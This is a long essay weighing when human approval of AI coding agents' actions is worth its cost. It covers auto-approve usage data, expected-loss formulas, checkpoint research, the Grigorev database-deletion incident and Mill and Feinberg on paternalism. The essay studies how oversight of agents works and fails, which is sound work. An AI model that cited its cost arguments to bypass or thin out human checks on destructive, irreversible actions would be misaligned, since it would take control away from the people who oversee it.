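Retention is probably not that lopsided, but the users with the most sessions in Anthropic's data are certainly unusual. The auto-approve figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Somebody working at that rate, perhaps with several agents running at once, has more reason than most to turn off approval prompts. Surveys have a similar gap. Wu and colleagues recruited only current users,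 so their sample excludes anyone who gave up on agents after, for example, losing a database.

The three explanations predict different things, and suitable data could separate them.

| What to measure | If trust is justified | If it is habituation | If it is selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people's settings at 10 sessions and at 750 | Looser at 750 | Looser at 750 | Much the same |
| Catch rate for planted dangerous commands, for the same people over time | Holds up where they still review | Falls | Much the same |
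| Which actions they stop reviewing | Mostly routine ones | Risky ones too | No change |
| What they do with an unfamiliar agent | Review closely again | Carry on approving | Whatever they did before |

Anthropic should be able to fill in the first row from records it already has. The second row needs an experiment like the one with 1,053 testers, repeated with the same people months apart. The August change of default also offers a rough natural experiment, since people who joined just before and after it probably differ little except in the default they started with. Someone would also have to ask the people who left why they did.

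The published evidence supports a mixture of all three, with enough people admitting to habituation that it can't be a minor part.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

The February analysis measures experience by the number of sessions a person has run. This shows how familiar they are with Claude Code, but someone who knows the tool well may still know little about the task they are using it for.

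Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at the other kind of knowledge, how well users understand their task. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's apparent understanding from novice to expert. The rating was specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong.

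Experts' prompts set off about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users, which is weak evidence of the selection effect. The model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent, so the ratings aren't fully independent of how the sessions went.

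People who know the subject hand over more work per instruction, and the results suggest that they are often right to. But knowing the subject doesn't show that they can judge a permission prompt. An accountant can tell that a reconciliation is wrong, but may not know that the command on the screen will overwrite last year's ledger. Someone who has used the tool for 750 sessions may recognise the command at once and still miss the error in the accounts.

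*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99. The developers planned the work and supervised agents closely rather than letting them run completely on their own, although they didn't always read the code. This can fit with the February finding, because a developer can turn off prompts and still control the work through plans and frequent corrections. The agents of 2025 were also much weaker, so close supervision may have been useful more often.

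### A loss, and what changed afterwards

Alexey Grigorev had both kinds of knowledge. He teaches Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud systems, and he knew Claude Code well enough to run it with permission checks off. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had destroyed the live system behind his online courses, including a database with years of course data.

Grigorev explains what happened in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Terraform keeps a record of everything it has built, and he had left that record on his old computer. On his new laptop, Terraform found no record, so it planned to create a hundred components when he expected five or six. With approval prompts off, the agent was already building them before he realized how many there were. He stopped it and asked it to remove the duplicates, telling it to leave the live system alone and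 show him a list first.

He then transferred the old record, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder, so the record there now described the live system. When the agent suggested deleting everything in the record at once instead of one item at a time, he agreed. This deleted the database and the automatic backups, which he hadn't known were tied to it. The cloud provider had kept a copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

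Grigorev was supervising, although Tom's Hardware attributed the loss to improper supervision. He interrupted once, after the first components had been built, and he approved the command that caused the loss because he misunderstood what it would delete. Another prompt would probably have repeated a question he had just answered.

The changes he made afterwards mostly limited the damage a mistaken approval could do. He turned on protection against deletion, put the new project under a separate Terraform record, and set up a nightly backup stored independently of the database. He kept everything in one cloud account because splitting it seemed too much work for one person. He doesn't want to go back to working without agents, and he says he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

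Fisher, the engineer who gave up on prompts, would support the new limits. He argues convincingly that agents should have restricted credentials, as employees do. He also argues that turning prompts off is safer because it forces people to set those restrictions, but Grigorev had turned them off and still left the agent with access to his live database.

Others become more cautious without having suffered a loss themselves. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* did so after reading "horror stories" about agents, and now asks why an agent is trying to delete something and prefers to delete it by hand. This reaction may not be typical, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of incidents were, on average, less careful with approvals.

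### Is a changed intuition evidence?

When experienced users say that approving every action is pointless, how much their opinion should count depends on why they came to hold it. If they have learned how the agent performs, their opinion is evidence about the agent. If they have just got used to clicking, the agent may be as risky as before. And if everyone who disagreed has stopped using the agent, a survey of experienced users will find agreement whatever the risk. A supervisor who formally entrusts a trainee with a task has at least watched the trainee do it, whereas users decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

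Even a careful user with a good memory can't learn much about rare harms from their own experience. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing serious harm. The chance of running 1,000 actions without serious harm is then (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%. If 1,000 people each ran that many actions, about 820 could truthfully say that the agent had never caused them serious harm, while the other 180 would have suffered about 200 serious harms between them.

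If someone starts out thinking an agent is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a one-in-5,000 risk per action, 1,000 clean actions should raise their estimate that it is safe from 50% to about 55%, which is little reason to remove a safeguard.

A thousand actions isn't much, though. According to Anthropic's June report, a typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so a user would reach a thousand actions in about 25 sessions. At the same rate, 750 sessions come to about 30,000 actions, and a clean record of that length is useful evidence for the user.

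| Actions without serious harm | Chance of this if the risk is 1 in 5,000 | Chance of this if the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 95% |
| 15,000 | 5% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 74% |

The heaviest users can therefore rule out a one-in-5,000 risk in their own work, provided they would have noticed the harm, but not a risk of one in 100,000. That smaller risk would still matter a great deal if the harm were the loss of a company's records.

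Most of those 30,000 actions could not have done lasting damage. In February Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, looked irreversible. If Claude Code were similar, 30,000 actions would include about 240 irreversible ones. If one in 500 of those went badly wrong, about 62% of these very experienced users would never have seen it happen. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but people change projects, companies release new models, and Grigorev bought a new laptop.

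A loss can also lead someone to overestimate the risk. Someone who has had one disaster in 1,000 actions might put the risk at one in 1,000, which is five times too high if the true figure is one in 5,000. Grigorev learned from his loss that his backups would disappear along with his database. That was more useful to know than a rate, because he could fix the problem however rare such accidents are.

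Experience is a much better guide to common problems. Users know how long prompts take and which ones never give them any information, and they see agents misunderstand requests often enough to learn the pattern. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked were more likely to want it to check in when it departed from the plan (59% against 34%). Those who had stepped in because an agent took too long or cost too much were more likely to want a check-in when either ran over (63% against 20%). They found no such link for risky commands.

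Experienced users generally still want to be involved. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for coding agents that adjust how often they ask, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and only two wanted them solely when something risky or unexpected happened. Experienced users are well placed to judge when a check helps keep work on track. The combined records of thousands of users provide better evidence about rare, serious harms, and the companies that sell the agents hold most of those records.

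## When is a check worth what it costs?

Even a user who knew exactly how often an agent went wrong would have to decide which of its actions were worth stopping for. Reading a prompt takes time, most prompts turn out to be fine, and some mistakes are cheaper to fix than to prevent. One way to decide is to compare what a check saves on average with what it costs. That takes four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
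- *d* is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of checking, mostly the reviewer's time.

Without a check, the expected loss from an action is p × L. With one, the user pays c every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. The check is worthwhile if c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

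p × d × L > c

### Some worked figures

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $500, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. A five-second glance at an action then costs about 8 cents. If glances stop 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, each one saves about 7 cents on average (0.001 × 0.136 × $500). A careful one-minute review costs $1 and saves 45 cents on average if such reviews stop 90% of harmful actions.

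| Check | Loss from a harmful action | Average saving | Cost | Gain or loss per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second glance (d = 0.136) | $500 | 7 cents | 8 cents | −1 cent |
| Careful minute (d = 0.9) | $500 | 45 cents | $1 | −55 cents |
| Five-second glance (d = 0.136) | $50,000 | $6.80 | 8 cents | +$6.72 |
| Careful minute (d = 0.9) | $50,000 | $45 | $1 | +$44 |

Neither check is worth making when the loss would be $500. Both are worth making at $50,000, but the careful minute is worth far more. On these figures, a glance is the best choice only when the loss is between about $610 and $1,200. For smaller losses it's better not to look, and for larger ones it's better to look carefully. Many people who approve actions manually glance at every prompt, though a glance is the right choice for very few prompts.

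The 90% figure is a guess, and probably too high. With the best prompt that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tried, volunteers refused 76% of harmful requests and took about 33 seconds over each. For a potential loss of $500, a check like that would save 38 cents on average and cost 55 cents, so it wouldn't be worth doing either.

If an automated check has already looked at the action, d should count only the harmful actions that the person would catch and the automated check would miss. In Anthropic's experiment, there were six of these among 1,053 dangerous commands, or 0.6%. With a potential loss of $500, adding a human glance to the automated check then saves about a third of a cent. The potential loss would have to be nearly $15,000 for the glance to save as much as it costs.

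The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If a reviewer refuses 3% of them and each refusal takes two minutes to sort out, that adds an average of 6 cents to each check, so a glance costs 14 cents instead of 8.

### The cost of interrupting someone

A user may need only five seconds to read a prompt, but they also have to stop work and then find their place again. If that takes another minute of concentration, a glance costs $1.08, and the loss has to reach about $8,000 before the check is worth making. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (batches of proposed code changes). Anthropic sells the product, and the most productive programmers may have adopted the setting first, so fewer interruptions probably explain only part of the difference.

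The burden of a check also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several agents and can answer only one question at a time. In its example, an agent building a sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, while another, working on an online checkout, asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The model assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for answering, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. The researchers proved that no policy that considers each task separately can be optimal, because answering one agent may hold up another with a more urgent question.

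An agent with other work to do can often ask early without losing much time, since the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31%, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The researchers assumed that the person's answers were always correct, so their model leaves out the effect of tiredness on the share of errors a person catches.

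Unnecessary prompts could be expensive if they make users worse at catching dangerous actions. Suppose a session includes one action with a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and at that rate a glance at the risky action saves $85 on average. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, which reduces the saving to $25. The experiment couldn't establish that the prompts caused this decline, but if they did, 50 routine prompts cost the user about $4 in time and $60 in lost protection.

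### Act, ask or do nothing

Researchers made this kind of calculation long before language models. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut used the words of a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask the user first, or do nothing.

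Horvitz's method gives each combination of what the program does and what the user wants a score from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the scores by the probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected score. These scores are invented for illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these scores, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below about 31%, ask if it is between 31% and 80%, and act if it is higher. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. Users could set the scores or the two thresholds themselves.

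An agent should stop asking once the chance that an action is harmful falls below c ÷ (d × L), where c is the cost of the check, d is the chance that the check catches the harm, and L is the loss if it doesn't. For a careful one-minute check, that threshold is about one in 450 if the loss is $500 and one in 45,000 if it is $50,000. When LookOut guessed wrong, the user lost a few seconds closing a window, so it could act with far less certainty.

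Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. An agent that leaves an email as a draft follows the same advice.

### Reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that write, test and defend software, lists five properties that should determine how far to automate an action. It calls reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of the harm, the time available for review, whether the action can be independently verified, and whether an attacker could influence it. Most of these fit the formula. Severity and reversibility determine L, a good independent test raises d, and exposure to attackers raises p. Time is different, because a person can't check a decision that can't wait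 for them.

Suppose an agent might delete a database that would cost $50,000 to rebuild, and one in 1,000 of its actions is harmful. A minute of careful review is then worth $45 per action. With a good backup from the night before, the owner would lose only a day's changes and the time it takes to restore the rest, perhaps $500 altogether. That reduces the value of the review to 45 cents, so it is no longer worth doing. The backup reduces the expected loss by $49.50 per action, which is more than the review saved, and it works just as well when the reviewer is tired.

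This depends on the backup being there when the owner needs it. Alexey Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared in the same operation that deleted his database, so his L was far higher than he thought. If the backup has a 5% chance of failing, the average loss is 0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $50,000, or about $3,000. The careful minute then saves $2.68, which makes the check worthwhile again. Testing the backup once would probably be a better use of the time than checking every command.

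Some losses can't be undone. Anthropic grades the harm in agent sessions from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The company would still have its copy of the code, but it couldn't make other people forget what they had read. For messages, publications and payments, the sensible options are often a check beforehand or a delay before the action takes effect.

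### Where to stop in a long task

If every action has the same risk, loss and cost of checking, then under the formula either every action is worth checking or none is. In a long task, though, one error often leads to others. An agent that misreads the first invoice may fill a whole spreadsheet with wrong figures, so the loss from an early mistake grows until somebody finds it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for placing checkpoints in such tasks. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly followed the same cycle:

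1. **Confirm.** Look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, go back through the steps in order to find the first error.
3. **Correct.** Tell the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redo.** Wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One said of checking everything, "I'd rather do it myself".

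If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of a ten-step task and the user checks only at the end, the user reads two steps to find the error and the agent has to redo nine. With a checkpoint after step 5, the user still reads two steps, but the agent redoes only four. If the error is at step 10, the agent redoes one step with or without the checkpoint, but the checkpoint leaves the user less to read at the end, since they have already confirmed the first five steps.

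The model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Write a(k) for the chance that the agent gets step k right, and V(j) for the shortest expected time needed to finish once the user has confirmed step j. The expected time from step i is then:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

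The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. P(no error) is a(i+1) × … × a(j), and P(first error at m) is a(i+1) × … × a(m−1) × (1 − a(m)). The user always spends time confirming. If there is no error, they continue from step j. If there is one, they also spend time diagnosing it, correcting it and repeating work, then continue from the last good step. There is always a check at the end, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards, choosing the best next checkpoint for every starting point.

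In the paper's five-step example, the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the algorithm places the remaining checkpoints after steps 2, 3 and 5. The user checks often at the start, where the agent is most likely to make mistakes, then lets it do the last two steps before checking again.

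### The trial

Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people from a university community. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game, each with 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred the single check. Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229.

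As the ten-step example suggests, the benefit depended on where the error was. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The agent was a simulation that replayed fixed steps, and both trials in each pair contained a planted error, so the 13.54% is the saving on a task where something goes wrong. On a task with no errors, extra checkpoints only take up time. If they add ten seconds to a clean task and save 36 seconds on a faulty one, they break even when roughly one task in five contains an error. Under the researchers' settings, the agent had only about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without a mistake, and today's agents do much better on comparable work.

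In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step when the agent got each step right at most 70% of the time. When the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the best schedule had only a final check. The best schedules with randomly placed checkpoints had the same number of checkpoints and were only slightly slower, so the number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact position when the steps are similar.

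Time was also the only loss included in the model, and 78% of it was spent waiting for the agent. Someone who does other work while the agent runs loses much less when it repeats a few steps, and may lose more from a checkpoint if the agent waits for them to return.

The model also assumes that users notice every error when they check (d = 1), but in the researchers' own preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. A schedule designed to save time can't be relied on to prevent a disaster. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work add money and risk to the model and study mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

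### When to relax

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, would match human review to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Singapore's own framework for agents is more specific about when to require approval. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set.

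This is sound advice, and the formula helps to show its limits. A good record is evidence that p is low, but it doesn't change L. If p falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a careful one-minute check saves less than 5 cents when the loss is $500, so there is even less reason to make it. When the loss is $50,000, the check still saves $4.50 and is worth making.

The evidence needed also rises with the loss. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 450, an organisation needs about 1,350 actions in a row without harm. For one in 45,000, it needs about 135,000. The actions must be of the same kind, since a perfect record of renaming files is little evidence about deleting databases. Organisations can therefore relax routine checks fairly quickly, but few will ever have enough evidence to drop checks on their most dangerous actions.

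### Where the arithmetic falls short

Nobody knows p exactly, but often this doesn't matter. Someone who thinks the risk is between one in 100 and one in 10,000 should make the careful check when $50,000 is at stake, because the whole range is above the break-even point of one in 45,000. If the loss would be $5, the break-even point is between one in four and one in five, and the check isn't worth making. The uncertainty matters for losses in between, such as $500. It makes sense to check unfamiliar kinds of action first in those cases, because the user also learns something about the risk from each check.

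Estimating p is harder when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who knows that actions below a certain value go unchecked can split a theft into small actions. Each would pass the test on its own, so the user also has to consider their total value.

The formula also doesn't account for whether someone could recover from a very large loss. A one-in-100 chance of losing $100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $1, so the formula gives them equal weight. A large company can absorb either loss, but losing $100,000 could bankrupt a freelancer, and savings on earlier actions won't make up for that. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, proposes that an agent proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of a serious loss are each below a set limit. If a serious loss means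 more than $1,000 and the limit on its probability is one in a million, the $100,000 risk exceeds that limit and the $100 risk does not. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without waiting for instructions, also adds a limit on severe risk to the usual comparison of costs and benefits.

Such limits require somebody to estimate very small probabilities, and an agent's record seldom provides enough evidence. A more practical rule is to require review for whole categories of action, such as deleting a live database, whatever the estimated risk. A worthwhile check may still leave too much risk. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000, a minute of careful review reduces the expected loss from $50 to $5. If the action is worth only $2 to the user, it isn't worth letting the agent do it, even with the check.

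The formula also doesn't specify whose loss L is. Suppose an agent's email might reveal colleagues' salaries, which would give the sender an awkward hour, valued at $60, and cost the colleagues a total of $5,000. If the sender considers only their own loss, the careful minute saves about 5 cents, and they will skip it. If they count everyone's loss, it saves about $4.55, and they should spend the minute.

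Counting other people's losses doesn't fully settle whether to check. If the check cost $1 and saved the colleagues 90 cents, then under the formula, the sender should skip it. But the sender would save a minute while the colleagues bore a risk they hadn't agreed to. Most people accept small risks like this from one another every day, but the case for asking first is stronger when the loss is larger. Doctors and lawyers also have duties to patients and clients that they can't simply weigh against their own time.

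Preventing loss is only one reason to have a check. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a strict requirement, so an agent can't make up for a lack of permission by being useful. In their framework, a record lists what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only explicit, verified consent can extend these permissions, and a habit of accepting the agent's suggestions doesn't count. A user may reasonably want to approve every message sent in their name, even if the agent has never written a bad one.

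The formula also doesn't work for checks meant to make someone accountable or help them learn. If the agent never made a mistake, p would be zero and, by the formula, no check would be worthwhile, no matter how much a student might have learned from checking.

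## How much review may people give up on their own machines?

A user who decides that a check isn't worth the effort may be wrong. If an agent then deletes the only copy of their holiday photographs, they will wish they had read the approval prompt. But the photographs and the decision were theirs, and it isn't obvious that anyone else should have required them to read it.

### The case for leaving it to the user

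The best-known defence of letting people take such risks is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill held that society may force or pressure an adult to do something only to prevent harm to other people, not for the adult's own good. He called the individual "sovereign" over their own body and mind, though others may still warn, argue and plead.

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in someone's private affairs was that the public would probably get it wrong. At best it is judging what is good for other people, and often it considers only its own preferences. An agent's designer is in a similar position. A folder called "old" may hold an unpublished novel or 400 screenshots, and the designer can't know which, or how much the owner would mind losing it.

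Mill was writing about laws and public opinion. A permission prompt doesn't force anyone to do anything, and someone who hates prompts can try another agent. His principle therefore applies most directly to a law that made people approve every action, or to a market in which no agent let them turn the prompts off. His reasons still give some support to the case against a company making its prompts hard to avoid.

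Needless interruptions also add up. Anthropic says permission prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Someone who has to spend five seconds approving each move while an agent sorts 5,000 photographs faces about seven hours of clicking and will probably give up. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. By the same reasoning, making a task harder with prompts that a user can't turn off differs only in degree from banning the task.

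### People want different things

A single setting would also suit some people much better than others. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant that needed their data for everyday tasks such as booking travel. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, and could choose to share it always, share it just this time, refuse just this time, or never share it. The permanent answers varied a good deal between the eight areas of life that the tasks covered.

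| Area | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

People also disagreed about whether to share the same piece of data. They split almost evenly over account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers, while nearly everyone would share their music history. Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, and people who knew AI well gave more. A rule strict enough for people who would never share a licence number would mean unwanted approval requests for the half who would share it without much thought.

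But the participants often agreed to share data that the task didn't require. The researchers had added unnecessary data to five of the 20 questions, and 97% of participants shared more than the task needed at least once. When people correctly judged that the assistant didn't need something, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly believed it was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time, and nearly a third of their answers were "always share". Many of these people were misunderstanding what the assistant needed, not expressing an unusual taste for risk.

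No real data was at stake in the study, which may have made people careless. But the researchers first asked them about privacy and put a warning on every permission question, so they had more encouragement to be careful than most users get. The questions were about sharing data, and people may feel differently about an agent that deletes files.

Wu, Yang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn each person's preferences and answer for them. It matched their permanent answers 85.1% of the time, while a model that always said yes would have matched 69%. The model also allowed 15% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only the quarter or so of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time. A standard setting suits people with unusual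 preferences least, and the model seems to be least accurate for some of them.

### The unsafe bridge

Mill did allow one kind of interference with people for their own sake. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, Mill says the official may pull them back. This doesn't really infringe their liberty, he argues, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, the official should warn them and let them choose, since only they can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

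An agent can nearly always pause before it acts, so there is usually time for a warning. The exception for absorbed people is harder to apply. It might cover a programmer answering the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, but if being busy were enough, it would cover most of working life. Still, the exception suggests that a product should ask people before they start work, when they have attention to spare, how much review they want.

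In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a general test from the bridge example. Under his view, known as soft paternalism, others may stop people from harming themselves only when the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance makes a choice less voluntary. For example, someone who sprinkles arsenic on their eggs, thinking it is salt, hasn't chosen to eat arsenic.

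Feinberg imagines a patient asking a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient insists the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and the state may back the doctor's refusal. If he says he wants to be harmed, the request is so odd that others may check whether he is in his right mind. Feinberg's hardest case is a patient who understands the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg thinks the state should leave him alone unless the facts are extreme, such as an hour of mild euphoria followed by a painful death.

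People who turn off an agent's prompts can be in the first position or the last. One user wrongly believes that the agent can't touch anything outside the project folder. Another knows that it could wipe the whole disk, but has an offline copy of everything and would rather save the time. Both click the same button, but only the second has chosen the risk. Someone who lets an agent run Python without realising how much it can do is much like the patient who is wrong about the drug.

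In a later book, *Harm to Self*, Feinberg argued that the riskier the conduct, and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary a choice must be before others should stand back. Someone who sees a friend about to spread cherry jam on toast, thinking it is strawberry, might mention it but should not grab the knife. If the spread is arsenic, they must step in and find out whether the friend knows. Feinberg also gave up his earlier standard, which required something close to calm and fully informed deliberation. Few ordinary choices would meet it, so other people could interfere with almost anything.

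Feinberg's sliding standard can rise because the harm would be grave or likely, but not because the goal looks silly to an observer. Someone who wants an agent to rename 3,000 films overnight doesn't have to justify the project. But if the person doesn't know there is a safer way to do the same thing, Feinberg thinks a very dangerous choice may not be voluntary enough until they find out. "This mode is dangerous" is therefore a poor warning, and a better one would add that the agent could do the same job on a copy of the folder.

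### One warning or a hundred prompts

Mill would readily accept a clear warning when a user turns the prompts off. He defends labels on poison because no buyer could want to be ignorant of what is in the bottle. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate uses. A prompt before every file move is much more like the certificate than the label.

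A warning label alone doesn't meet Feinberg's standard, because the user has to understand the warning, and people often click past a standard disclaimer without taking it in. This hardly matters if the agent can reach only a folder of screenshots. If it can reach the whole disk and a bank account, the product could ask the user to pick from a short list what the agent would be able to delete, since a right answer would be better evidence of an informed choice than fifty clicks on "Allow".

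Once someone has understood and accepted a risk, asking about it again adds nothing, but a later prompt can be justified if it gives them a new fact. A user who accepts that an agent may delete old drafts hasn't accepted that it may erase the backup drive. Alexey Grigorev agreed to the command that destroyed his course database. A prompt saying that the command would also delete his backups would have given him a new fact, like the warning at the bridge.

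Feinberg also lets others stop a person and check when hardly anyone would knowingly do what that person seems about to do. Deleting one's only backup meets this condition, but turning off prompts in general doesn't, because it is common. An agent can therefore reasonably ask before deleting a user's only backup, even if the user has turned off all other prompts, provided it goes ahead once they confirm. If the user then asks never to see this question again, knowing what they are giving up, soft paternalism gives the company no reason to refuse.

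Some users will want more obstacles than any company would impose on them. Feinberg mentions Odysseus, who arranged in advance for his crew to tie him to the mast. Someone who knows they stop reading what they approve by mid-afternoon might lock their archive behind a password that the agent doesn't have. Neither Mill nor Feinberg would object, because that person is restricting themselves.

### Competent to say yes but not no?

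Medical ethicists have argued for decades about a similar sliding standard. In *Deciding for Others* (1990), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that how competent a patient must be should depend on how risky the decision is. A patient would need to show only a little understanding to accept a safe and effective antibiotic, but much more to refuse it and risk dying of the infection.

Mark Wicclair objected that the same patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Both answers concern the same drug and the same facts, so a patient who understands enough to say yes seems to understand enough to say no. A doctor could also abuse such a standard by questioning patients' competence only when they disagree. *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997) replies that this asymmetry isn't a real problem for the standard. *A Pragmatic Argument for an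 Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas, 2022) also defends treating the two answers differently.

On Buchanan and Brock's view, a user could leave the prompts on without explaining anything, but would have to show some understanding before turning them off. A similar difference already exists between the two answers to a single prompt. Nobody minds if a user clicks "Deny" without understanding a command, because this usually wastes only a little time, while carelessly clicking "Allow" might lose them their files. The asymmetry doesn't seem very troubling in cases like these.

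Requiring users to prove their competence before they choose the riskier option is more troubling when people disagree about which option is riskier. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If that holds generally, manual approval is the riskier choice, and users would have to prove their competence to keep approving each action. That seems perverse, because they may want to make the decisions themselves even if a model would make fewer mistakes, as people often do with their own affairs. The requirement would also give a lot of power to whoever estimates the risks, which for most agents is the company selling them.

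*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) suggests a way to keep the sliding standard without the odd result. It assumes that patients have the capacity to decide, and applies the higher standard to the evidence for that capacity. On this approach, saying yes and saying no require the same ability, but others may want more evidence of it before acting on the riskier answer.

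This fits agents better than the original version does. Nearly any adult is capable of deciding whether to see permission prompts, but they may not know a relevant fact, such as whether the agent can reach their email. The company can tell them and, if the stakes are high, check that they have understood. After that, it should do as they ask, even if it would have chosen differently.

### Whose risk is it?

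This assumes that the user is the one at risk. Mill protected conduct that affects only the person doing it, or that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He knew that almost anything a person does can affect others indirectly, and thought society should tolerate most of that for the sake of freedom. But he did not protect conduct that poses a definite risk of damage to someone else or breaches a specific duty. He wrote that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

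By that test, if an agent deletes someone's novel and they are gloomy for a week, their family has to put up with it. But a client doesn't have to put up with an agent posting their bank details online, even if the person who ran the agent owned the laptop. Most personal computers hold both the owner's own work and other people's private information.

| On the computer | Who could lose by a mistake | Who can accept the risk |
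|---|---|---|
| The user's own drafts and photographs | The user | The user |
| A photo library shared with a partner | Both of them | Both, once the user has asked |
| Years of messages from friends | The user and the friends | The user only for their own part, since few people could ask everyone |
| Customer records from work | The customers and the employer | The employer, within its duties to customers |

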